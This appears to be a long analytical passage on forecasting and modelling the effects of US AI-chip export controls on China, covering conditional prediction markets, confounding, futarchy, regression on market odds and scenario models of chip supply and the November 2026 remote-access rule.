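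Metaculus has annulled other conditional forecasts because their conditions were not met. In *US restricts compute before 2026?*, 12 people forecast when AI systems would be able to develop AI software. Their median date was April 2027 without US limits on computing power and July 2028 with them, a difference of 15 months. The US imposed no such limits, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. In *LLM cyberattack/virus/worm before 2025?*, 28 people gave Nvidia's shares a 1% chance of falling below $250 whether or not such an attack happened. Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed an attack.

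Asking many similar questions would make it more likely that some forecasts about restrictions can be scored. If each of 20 possible restrictions has a 15% chance of happening, about three should happen, and forecasters would be scored on their estimates for those three. Longer deadlines would also make each restriction more likely to happen in time, though forecasters would wait longer for their scores.

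### Value if there is a restriction, or because of it

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a restriction. Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets give only conditional probabilities, which can reflect a common cause. For example, people who carry umbrellas are more likely to get wet than people who don't, because rain makes people carry umbrellas and also gets them wet.

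Governments are more likely to restrict AI chips when AI looks important, which is also when Nvidia is worth most. Suppose forecasters think an AI boom and an AI slump are equally likely, and expect the following:

| | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a restriction | 40% | 10% |
| Nvidia's value without a restriction | $5.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Nvidia's value with a restriction | $4.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |

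A restriction lowers Nvidia's value by 4% in either case. The chance of a boom with a restriction is 0.5 × 40% = 20%, and the chance of a slump with one is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. If a restriction happens, the chance that there is also a boom is therefore 20 ÷ 25 = 80%. If it doesn't happen, the chance of a boom is 30 ÷ 75 = 40%. An honest forecaster will report

value if there is a restriction = 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 2.4 = $4.32 trillion

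value if there is no restriction = 0.4 × 5.0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = $3.50 trillion.

In this example, the restriction lowers Nvidia's expected value by $150 billion, from $3.75 trillion to $3.60 trillion, but subtracting one conditional forecast from the other makes it appear to raise the company's value by $820 billion. The forecasters correctly answered the question Metaculus asked, but the difference between their two forecasts doesn't measure the restriction's effect.

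The error can be large even if the link between the boom and the restriction is weak. If the chance of a restriction is 26% in a boom and 24% in a slump, the apparent effect is a loss of $85 billion, just over half the real loss. The boom doubles Nvidia's value while the restriction changes it by only 4%, so a small difference in the odds of a boom can hide much of the restriction's effect.

The bias can also go the other way. In November 2026 the scandal over Jensen Huang lowered Nvidia's share price and probably made the remote-access rule more likely. A forecaster who expected this would have predicted a low value for Nvidia if the rule came, partly because of the scandal. The difference between the forecasts with and without the rule would have exaggerated the harm from the rule.

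### Separating cause from coincidence

One remedy is to condition on more facts. Forecasters in the example could give separate answers for a boom and a slump. For a boom, they would report $4.8 trillion with a restriction and $5.0 trillion without one. For a slump, they would report $2.4 trillion with a restriction and $2.5 trillion without one. Comparing the figures within each pair gives the correct 4% loss. But adding conditions makes the testing problem worse, because the chance of a slump with a restriction is only 5%.

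The extra facts must also be ones the restriction doesn't change. Suppose forecasters are asked to estimate Nvidia's value with and without a restriction, assuming in both cases that sales to Malaysia stay the same. If the restriction lowers Nvidia's value by reducing those sales, the comparison will leave out that loss.

Another remedy is to ask just before the decision, when forecasters know most of what officials know. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted conditional markets for decades, argues in *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias that conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that market prices don't include. If everyone already knows that AI is booming, the forecast of Nvidia's value becomes $4.8 trillion with a restriction and $5.0 trillion without one. Forecasters still don't know how officials will decide, but that may depend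 on things that have little to do with Nvidia's value.

Hanson illustrates the problem with a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only roughly how each choice would affect the share price, but the board knows exactly and chooses accordingly. When traders value the shares, they therefore assume the board had good reasons for its choice. This makes keeping the chief executive look better, even though traders' information favours dismissal. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and thinks such errors are rare.

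According to notes of a conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Hanson wanted to set up markets on the share price of each Fortune 500 company conditional on its chief executive leaving within the next quarter. He guessed that launching them would cost about $1 million. For Nvidia in November 2026, such a market would have had to separate the effect of losing Huang from that of the revelations that made him leave.

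Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing clearly when the decision will be made. Both are difficult with export controls, because officials write the rules in private and one market on chip exports bars anyone with material non-public information (Octagon AI, 2026). Votes in Congress suit this method better because their dates and much of the debate are public. For example, a forecast of Nvidia's value made on the morning of a vote on the AI Overwatch Act would be more useful than one made a year before an agency rule.

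The most reliable remedy is to randomise some decisions. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. Traders would set prices that apply only if the coin decides. In the example, a boom would be equally likely whichever way the coin landed, so the prices would be $3.60 trillion and $3.75 trillion, and their difference would be the correct loss of $150 billion. However, each coin result has only a 1 in 72 chance of deciding the policy, so traders would have little reason to research either.

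Hanson also proposes a less demanding version, in which a government that follows market advice randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. Officials who think a rule protects national security are unlikely to drop it at random. They might agree to randomise decisions on borderline export licences, though that would measure the effect of individual licences rather than of a whole rule.

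Hanson is probably right that the bias is often small when traders know as much as the people deciding. His argument applies poorly to chip restrictions, because officials rely on classified information and AI's importance affects both their decision and Nvidia's value.

### When forecasts influence the decision

The problems get harder if officials use the forecasts to choose a policy. Hanson has proposed such a system, called futarchy, in which policymakers would define a measure of national welfare and adopt whichever policies market prices indicated would raise it most (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006, *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*).

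The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders in some decision markets can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two export rules has the better market odds of keeping Chinese AI at least nine months behind. Trades on the rejected rule are cancelled. A well-informed trader knows the true chances:

| | True chance of success | Market price | Profit on 1,000 contracts |
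|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% | 65 cents | $150 |
| Rule B | 70% | 30 cents | $400 |

Suppose the trader can buy 1,000 contracts on each rule at these prices, and that buying them moves each rule's price to its true chance. If the trader buys both, rule A ends at 80 cents and rule B at 70, so the government chooses rule A and the trader makes $150. If the trader buys only rule B, it ends at 70 cents while rule A stays at 65. The government then chooses the worse rule, and the trader makes $400 by keeping quiet about rule A, without lying about either rule.

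*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution by Yiling Chen and colleagues, in which the government chooses partly at random. It might take the favoured rule 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, dividing traders' profits by the probability of the choice it made. The trader's expected profit from buying rule A is then

0.95 × ($150 ÷ 0.95) = $150,

and from buying rule B it is 0.05 × ($400 ÷ 0.05) = $400. The trader earns both by correcting both prices, whichever rule is ahead, so there is no longer any reason to hide information. The cost is that the government must sometimes adopt the rule it thinks is worse, and pay traders 20 times as much when it does. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

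Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that a conditional probability describes what to expect after observing an event, while a decision-maker needs to know what would follow from causing it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and rejects Hanson's remedies, including letting the market make the decision itself. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders might forecast higher welfare if the bull is built, even though it wastes money, because a country that builds one is probably doing well.

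This criticism applies most strongly to governments that follow market prices automatically. An analyst who uses a conditional forecast as one piece of evidence can ask why the branches differ and adjust for an obvious common cause. But someone could still manipulate the market if officials are known to be watching it, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz list manipulation among the main unsolved problems of prediction markets. Manipulation may also be cheap. By June 2026, traders had put only about $5,300 into one market on Nvidia's exports, a trivial sum for a company worth trillions of dollars.

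### Combining market odds with share prices

A researcher can estimate a restriction's effect by comparing prediction-market odds with share prices, without asking anyone for a conditional forecast. If Nvidia's shares tend to fall when the odds of a restriction rise, the size of the fall shows how harmful investors expect the restriction to be. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite their work with Andrew Leigh as an example. Before the Iraq war, the three economists estimated its expected effects by comparing market odds related to the war with oil and share prices.

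The method uses a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data:

r(t) = a + b × Δp(t) + e(t).

Here r(t) is Nvidia's abnormal return on day t in per cent, Δp(t) is the change in the probability of a restriction in percentage points, and e(t) is the gap between r(t) and the line. The slope b is the percentage change in the share price for each extra point of probability. Going from no chance of a restriction to certainty is a change of 100 points, so the full effect is 100 × b.

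Suppose a market on a new rule and Nvidia's shares moved as follows over four days:

| Day | Change in probability | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 points | −0.5% |
| 2 | −5 points | +0.1% |
| 3 | +15 points | −0.7% |
| 4 | −10 points | +0.3% |

These points lie exactly on the line r = −0.1 − 0.04 × Δp, so the implied effect of the rule is 100 × −0.04 = −4%. Unlike the event study of 16 November 2026, this estimate doesn't depend on a guess about how strongly investors already expected the rule.

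Real data are much noisier. Suppose the standard deviation is 2% for Nvidia's unexplained daily returns and 3 points for the daily change in probability. After n days, the standard error of the slope is about 2 ÷ (3 × √n). With 60 days of data it is 0.086, so the estimate of the full effect has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect an effect of 4%. For that effect to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the researcher would need about 1,070 trading days, or more than four years.

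Looking at minutes rather than days would help, because less unrelated news arrives in a few minutes. Over five minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, a share with a daily standard deviation of 2% typically moves by about 0.2%, so a sudden response to a new rule would stand out. Prediction markets can also react fast enough. Protos' *How quickly did Polymarket react to Nvidia news?* examined second-by-second prices when Huang resigned. One market on his departure passed 90% about 31 seconds after Nvidia's press release and was near its maximum within a minute.

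More data won't remove the bias that arises when the same news affects both the odds of a chip restriction and Nvidia's share price. On the day the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, President Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi Jinping, according to the Associated Press. If news of a dispute before such a meeting raises the odds of both chip restrictions and tariffs, Nvidia's shares may fall because of the tariffs, and the regression will attribute the fall to the restriction. News of an AI boom biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because it raises both the share price and the odds of a restriction. The same bias affects conditional forecasts.

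The method also assumes that the expected severity of the rule stays the same. If a leaked draft shows that the rule is both more likely and milder than investors had thought, the share price may rise along with the odds. Some of the probabilities may also be wrong. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that people are bad at distinguishing small chances from tiny ones, so a move from 1% to 3% may mean little.

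Prediction-market prices can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a contract that tracks the company's expected value at its stock-market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* concludes that the designation had no effect, but reports that traders gave it a 28% chance of surviving. If Anthropic would lose 10% of its value were the designation to survive, a 28% chance implies a fall of 2.8%, or about $15 billion. That would be hard to see in a price that had just moved by $75 billion in each direction.

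### Markets on the H20 and H200

Most prediction markets on chip exports are about a government decision or a delivery rather than a company's value. In Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025), 19 traders using play money put the chance of a ban at 10%. The market would resolve to No if any licence was in effect on 31 August 2025. The US government began granting licences that month, so the traders were probably right. But a forecast that the US would allow sales would have been a poor guide to Nvidia's revenue, because China discouraged the purchases.

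A market on Kalshi, an American exchange, avoids this problem because it settles as Yes only if someone confirms that H200s have physically arrived in mainland China before 2027. Licences, orders, payments and Nvidia's reported revenue from the chips aren't enough. Neither are deliveries to Hong Kong, where 600,000 H200s were reportedly stuck. But a single confirmed H200 would settle the market as Yes, so the market's price doesn't show whether China will get enough chips to matter.

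Octagon AI reports that the price jumped from 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026, and found no news that day that clearly explained the change. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* puts the price at 65% on 3 June and total trading at $5,340. One or two traders can move a market that small. In a regression that included 19 May, the jump would count as important news about exports, and that single day could determine the result.

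Wolfers and Zitzewitz found a similar problem two decades earlier. Markets need traders who bet for fun or out of overconfidence, because nobody profits from trading only with people who know as much as they do. Sports and elections attract such traders, but volume falls quickly as contracts become more technical, and contracts on export licensing are highly technical.

Thinly traded markets can also disagree with each other. Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* (2026) reports that the combined odds of a chip-licensing bill becoming law in 2026 fell from 42% to 29% in three days, with Kalshi at 24% and its competitor Polymarket at 34%. If both contracts covered exactly the same bills, someone could buy Yes on Kalshi for 24 cents and No on Polymarket for 66 cents, and make 10 cents before fees whatever happened. The gap suggests that the contracts differed or that too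 few people were trading to close it.

The article attributes the fall to the Commerce Department's withdrawal of a proposed worldwide licensing system. The withdrawal could equally have made a law more likely, by giving Congress a reason to act on its own. By early December three chip bills were on their way into the annual defence bill, so the low odds may prove wrong.

### The record of crowds, experts and AI

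The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research institute RAND, grew out of two earlier crowd-forecasting projects, Foretell and INFER. In the initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), users forecast whether new controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect between May and December 2025. Controls aimed at a single country, such as a rule covering only sales to China, didn't count.

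On 9 May the crowd put the probability at 55%, according to figures from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It fell to 10% by December and 5% at the close, and no such controls came. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better:

- The 55% forecast in May scores 0.55² = 0.30.
- A permanent forecast of 50% scores 0.25.
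- The final 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025.

The crowd was therefore slightly worse than a coin toss in May and very accurate at the end. Forecasting is easier near the end because little time remains for a new rule, but an early forecast is more useful to a company planning its sales.

Metaculus has run a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with questions such as whether a Chinese company would order a large number of domestic chips. On Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, about 1,800 people also forecast whether the United States would let China buy such chips before 14 March 2026, which it did not.

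All three of these policy questions, on cloud access, new controls and better chips, resolved No. Someone who always expects the government to do nothing before the deadline would have scored well on each, so they don't show whether crowds can recognise a restriction that is coming. Forecasts made before the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 or the remote-access rule of November 2026 would be a better test.

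Choosing better conditions is another way to improve these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has developed conditional trees, in which experts look for earlier events that would most change their view of a later one. Suppose experts see a 30% chance that Chinese AI will be more than a year behind by 2029, and consider two possible events:

| Event | Chance of event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Expected change |
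|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML stops selling immersion machines to China | 20% | 46% | 26% | 6.4 points |
| China loses all access to foreign memory | 2% | 80% | 29% | 2.0 points |

The expected change is the average size of the possible revisions to the 30% forecast, weighted by their probabilities. For the ASML event it is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points. Losing all foreign memory would change the forecast more if it happened, but it is so unlikely that experts would learn less on average from asking about it. By this measure, the Metaculus parent question was a poor choice by the end of 2024, when its probability had fallen to 1%.

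The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys panels of AI experts. These experts may understand chip supply better than a general crowd, which would help them judge a restriction's effects. They have no obvious advantage in predicting whether a president will approve a restriction, and those who work on export policy may have strong views about whether that policy works.

AI forecasters had roughly caught up with professionals on Metaculus questions by 2026. They could be especially useful for conditional forecasts because they can answer thousands of related questions for little money, including questions about events too unlikely to be worth a person's time. A researcher could ask the same system about Nvidia's value in a boom and a slump, with and without a restriction, and check that the answers are consistent. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and Metaculus can score a conditional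 forecast, whether from an AI or a person, only if the condition occurs. Matching professionals on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that AI systems, or the professionals, can forecast what a restriction would do.

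## Scenario models of what a restriction would change

A scenario model sets out the whole calculation, whereas Metaculus forecasters could give a figure for Nvidia's value without showing how they reached it. The modeller fixes the policy, gives each unknown quantity a value or a range, and works out the result. The model covers only what would follow from that policy, while a forecast also has to allow for governments changing their minds.

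In a scenario model, the modeller can change a restriction and hold everything else constant, which separates the restriction's effect from that of an AI boom. But the result depends on the causes and effects the modeller assumes, and several of the best-known models come from organisations that want a particular policy.

### How a scenario model works

Most models of the chip limits add up four sources:

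Chinese computing power = licensed imports + smuggled chips + Chinese-made chips + rented chips.

The modeller also has to decide how companies respond. If a rule stops rentals, for example, Chinese companies may smuggle more chips or buy more from Huawei.

Simple models use one value for each input, while others draw values at random from a range. Suppose smugglers bring in between 0.2 and 1.0 million H100-equivalents a year and Chinese factories make between 0.8 and 1.2 million, with every value in each range equally likely. The total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2 million, but a model that draws both numbers thousands of times will rarely get two very low or two very high ones, so 90% of its totals will fall between about 1.2 and 2.0 million.

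### A forecast of China's chip purchases in 2026

A forecast in The Substrate, an online publication, covered the first three sources but not rentals. It estimated that China would add 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. For comparison, the campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was planned to hold more than 300,000. About 60% of China's total would be H200s imported under licence, 25% would be Huawei chips made in China, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei Ascends made illegally abroad.

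The table converts the forecast to H100-equivalents, counting each B300 as 3.4 H100s, and compares it with later evidence from Nvidia's accounts and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

| Source | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imported H200s | 650,000 | At most 132,000 by late October |
| Huawei chips made in China | 270,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 160,000 | Unknown |
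| **Total** | **1.1 million** | **About 1.0 million, plus the unknown part** |

The total looks about right, but only because two large errors offset each other. China got at most a fifth of the forecast H200s, assuming $25,000 per chip. Nvidia's revenue would cover only about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, which Adamson and colleagues give as the bottom of the reported price range in 2025. Huawei is on course to make about three times as much computing power as forecast, partly by using slower memory in half its chips.

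The H200 forecast failed mainly because of the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that China was blocking H200 imports at the border to protect its own chip industry. If the doubtful report of 600,000 H200s stuck in Hong Kong is true, the number that reached Hong Kong was close to the forecast.

Nvidia's guidance, which left out these sales, was closer. But a company has good reason to leave out uncertain sales, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia had better judgement.

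### What selling better chips would have changed

Adamson and colleagues at the Institute for Progress modelled sales of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the processing power of a B300 at about half the price. They argued against the sales in an October 2025 report. They compared the computing power that the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026, excluding the chips each country already had.

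The model is simple enough to reproduce. American companies design chips worth P = 6.89 million B300-equivalents, S of which reach China. Chinese companies make another C = 0.167 million. The United States gets 75% of the American-designed chips that don't go to China, and its partners get the rest. If factories can't make extra chips to meet Chinese demand,

US advantage = 0.75 × (P − S) ÷ (C + S).

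With no sales and no smuggling, this gives an advantage of 0.75 × 6.89 ÷ 0.167 = 31. If factories can make extra chips, S drops out of the numerator and the advantage is slightly larger.

| Scenario | American chips reaching China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 times |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% of planned US output | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
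| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Aggressive sales | 45% of planned US output | From 1.6 times to a Chinese lead of 1.1 times |

China's own output is so small in this model that smuggling just 4% of American output removes nearly two-thirds of the US advantage.

Epoch AI later estimated Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000. The model assumed about 16 million for Nvidia and 633,000 for all Chinese designers combined. If Epoch AI's figures replace these and the model's other assumptions stay the same, the advantage under a ban with no smuggling would be 21 times rather than 31.

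The sales scenarios have a bigger problem, which is whether China could pay. A B30A would reportedly cost $22,500, or $45,000 per B300-equivalent. In the baseline scenario China buys 45% of Nvidia's 4.34 million, which costs

0.45 × 4.34 million × $45,000 = $88 billion.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would together spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. The baseline scenario would use most of that on chips, before any spending on buildings and power. The aggressive scenario would cost $140 billion. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, and the government might help, but the conservative scenario, at $51 billion, seems the most realistic.

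After President Trump decided against selling the B30A, the debate moved to the H200. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adapts the model to that chip. It assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much as in the earlier scenarios, with up to $15 billion in subsidies, but get less computing power for their money. In the model, unlimited sales would reduce the US advantage from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times.

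The range from 21 to 49 depends on whether developers calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. A B300 can do three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, while Hopper and Huawei chips can't calculate in 4-bit form. The model treats about 70% of American output as able to use 4-bit arithmetic, so if developers learn to exploit it fully, the advantage becomes

21 × (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) = 50,

or about 49 before rounding. Any ratio between two countries' computing power therefore depends partly on which kind of arithmetic the modeller counts.

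Actual sales were far from unlimited, with at most 132,000 of the 879,000 approved chips delivered. If each chip is counted as one H100, the simpler B30A formula shows that delivering all the approved chips would have reduced the US advantage from 31 times to about 12. With only the delivered chips, the advantage is still at least 25 times.

### The case for sales

Those who favour sales have mostly modelled what American companies would lose without them, rather than how much computing power China would gain from them. The Boston Consulting Group and Information Technology and Innovation Foundation studies estimate the companies' lost revenue and research. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, argues that sales would slow Huawei's growth.

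Adamson and colleagues' model assumes that American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. It also covers only one year, so it can't test an argument about long-run growth. An invented example shows how much the period matters. Suppose Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year, and its output then doubles every year if the United States sells China no chips, but grows by only 50% a year if the United States sells China 1 million a year.

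| China's total after | No American sales | With American sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 2 years | 3.0 million | 4.5 million |
| 3 years | 7.0 million | 7.8 million |
| 4 years | 15.0 million | 12.1 million |

In this scenario, selling US AI chips to China leaves it with more computing power for three years and less after four. The case for sales therefore depends on Huawei being able to grow quickly and on lost customers slowing that growth. Neither seems likely while memory and chipmaking machines limit Huawei's output. If Huawei grows at the same rate either way, sales give China an extra million H100-equivalents a year.

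### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, presents two narrative scenarios. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese developers from copying American models and promotes American AI abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, policymakers loosen the controls or fail to act, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

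In the second scenario, China meets its own needs with licensed, smuggled and rented American chips, which frees older Chinese chips for data centres that Huawei and Alibaba run abroad. American sales would then help Huawei compete in other countries, which is the reverse of Nvidia's argument.

Anthropic gives no probabilities for its scenarios and no calculation for the 12-to-24-month lead. Its first scenario changes several policies at once, so readers can't tell how much of the lead would come from chip limits. The paper leaves out mixed cases, such as strict chip controls that fail to stop copying.

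The rule of 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the US advantage in computing power allows a rough check. On that rule, a 12-month lead without copying needs a 13-fold advantage, slightly less than the present 16-fold one, and a 24-month lead needs

2^(24 ÷ 3.25) = 167 times.

The United States could reach the bottom of Anthropic's range by stopping all copying, without further limits on chips. To reach the top, it would need ten times its present advantage. Anthropic could reply that the rule will stop working, because the company expects AI to do more of the research that produces better AI, which would make a lead in computing power compound.

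Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers and needs large amounts of computing power, which could be easier to get if Chinese buyers faced limits. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing of Anthropic's paper "no coincidence". The paper is better evidence of Anthropic's policy preferences than of the effects of chip limits, though these criticisms don't show that its scenarios are wrong.

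### A small model of the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is easier to model because it affects mainly one of the four sources. Suppose rentals provide 24% of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimates. Full enforcement would remove that 24%, while blocking half the rentals would remove 12%. If Chinese companies replaced a third of what they lost under full enforcement, the net loss would be 16%.

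Percentages are hard to interpret when computing power grows so fast, so it helps to convert them into time. If a country loses a share L of its computing power, and that power doubles every D months, the delay is

D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − L)).

With L at 24%, the logarithm is 0.4, so China loses 0.4 of a doubling. If its computing power doubles every 9 months, it will reach any given level about 3.6 months later than it would have without the restriction.

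| Case | Probability | Computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | 20% | 24% | 3.6 months |
| Half enforcement | 50% | 12% | 1.7 months |
| Full enforcement, a third replaced | 30% | 16% | 2.3 months |
| **Weighted average** | | **15.6%** | **2.2 months** |

The probabilities are judgements. Half enforcement gets the most weight because the Commerce Department has to enforce a rule it did not want to take responsibility for. WilmerHale points out that the department's announcement described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Swapping the first two probabilities raises the average delay only to 2.8 months.

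The next table starts from full enforcement with nothing replaced, a delay of 3.6 months, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented share of China's computing power | 20% to 36% | 2.9 to 5.8 months |
| Share of rentals that the rule stops | 25% to 100% | 0.8 to 3.6 months |
| Share of the loss that companies replace | Two-thirds to none | 1.1 to 3.6 months |
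| Doubling time | 9 to 13 months | 3.6 to 5.1 months |

Enforcement has the largest proportional effect, changing the delay more than fourfold. The doubling time has the smallest effect, though Chinese sources disagree about it. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that implies a doubling every 13 months. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* cites an official who puts growth at 146% in the year to September 2026, which implies a doubling about every 9 months. A longer doubling time lengthens the delay because China takes longer to make up the same loss.

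This model treats the loss as a single cut, but Chinese companies were planning to rent much more. In the Institute for Progress forecast that ServerNews reports, rentals make up 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so losing them would leave 6.0 million, or 32% less. If the total takes a year to grow from 4.6 million, it doubles about every 13 months and the delay is

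12.8 × log₂(8.8 ÷ 6.0) = 7.1 months.

This is twice the first estimate, though both start from the same institute's figures, because the rule also prevents future growth.

### ChinaTalk's model of the same rule

ChinaTalk, which welcomed the rule, published a more detailed model a week after the rule came out. The model covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, where rentals make up about a third of the computing power. Its main result is that the rule would extend the US lead by six months.

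The estimated delay depends mostly on what ChinaTalk calls the rule's reach, the share of China's rented computing power that the rule stops. Every ten percentage points of reach add slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay implies that the rule stops a little over half of that computing power. Uncertainty about reach accounts for about half the spread in the results.

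Reach depends on what the rule covers, how many licences the government grants and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries. For example, if the rule covers 95% of rentals, the government refuses licences for 80% of those and 30% of the refused computing power leaks through anyway, then

reach = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 53%.

None of these three figures looks like a failure on its own, but together they nearly halve the effect. The rule should at least be easy to monitor at first, because ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. Tenants may spread out across more sites once they have a reason to hide.

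ChinaTalk's model also leaves out the rule's limits on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu. If these pauses last and cover many AI chips, the total delay will be longer than the model's estimate.

### Why lost computing power isn't lost ability

A 3.6-month delay in computing power may delay Chinese models by less than that, because developers can improve their methods, copy from American models, or move chips from serving users to training. Under the rule of 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, losing 0.4 of a doubling adds only 1.3 months to the capability lag, or about half that if copying keeps closing half the gap.

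The effect will also vary between companies. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and will get the best Chinese ones first. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and need new models to raise money. With a national average of 24%, the loss could therefore be small for ByteDance but crippling for Moonshot.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes a person familiar with Moonshot who expects that losing all foreign computing power would lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. If that time depends only on computing power, Moonshot must be renting more than half of its computing power abroad. A company that loses 60% of its computing power falls behind by 1.3 doublings, or about 12 months at one doubling every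 9 months.

Lin also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects American defences against copying to affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on rentals would, because copying mostly helps with updates to existing models. Rental limits would do more to delay the big training runs needed for new models. The rule may therefore have little visible effect in its first months, even if it works.

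### Responses, policy changes and narrow ranges

Many scenario models are static, meaning they change the policy but assume everyone's behaviour stays the same. Chinese companies were already adapting to tighter supply before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and ordered over 6 million of a newer model, at least twice what Nvidia could make in 2027. These cards suit simpler work, and using them for it frees better chips for training.

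The article also reports that Nvidia more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers, which encouraged Chinese companies to rent chips instead of smuggling them. Ending rentals could push them back to smuggling. The incentive for smugglers is strong, since a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. If smuggled chips provide 22% of China's computing power and their supply grows by a quarter, the extra chips would add 5.5% of the original total and replace 23% of the lost rentals. A model that holds smuggling constant would leave out this replacement.

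Most models also assume that policy stays constant. ChinaTalk's model covers two years, but the US government made about seven major changes to its chip policy between January 2025 and November 2026, or one every three months. A modeller can treat the rule's survival as another uncertain input. If the government has a 30% chance of dropping the rule each year, the chance that it lasts two years is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the expected effect at the end of that period is about half the calculated effect.

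Ranges are often too narrow because modellers treat related inputs as independent. In the earlier example, 90% of the totals fell between 1.2 and 2.0 million when smuggling and Chinese production varied separately. If a shortage pushed both up together, the range would widen to between 1.1 and 2.1 million. With four or five related inputs the difference would be larger.

None of the six B30A scenarios with legal sales covers what happened with the H200, when Washington approved the sales and Beijing turned most of the chips away. In all six, Chinese companies buy at least 26% of Nvidia's planned output. Running more random draws cannot account for an event that the modeller left out. Adamson and colleagues suggested that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or shrink, and the institute's H200 report noted that China had imposed none on that chip.
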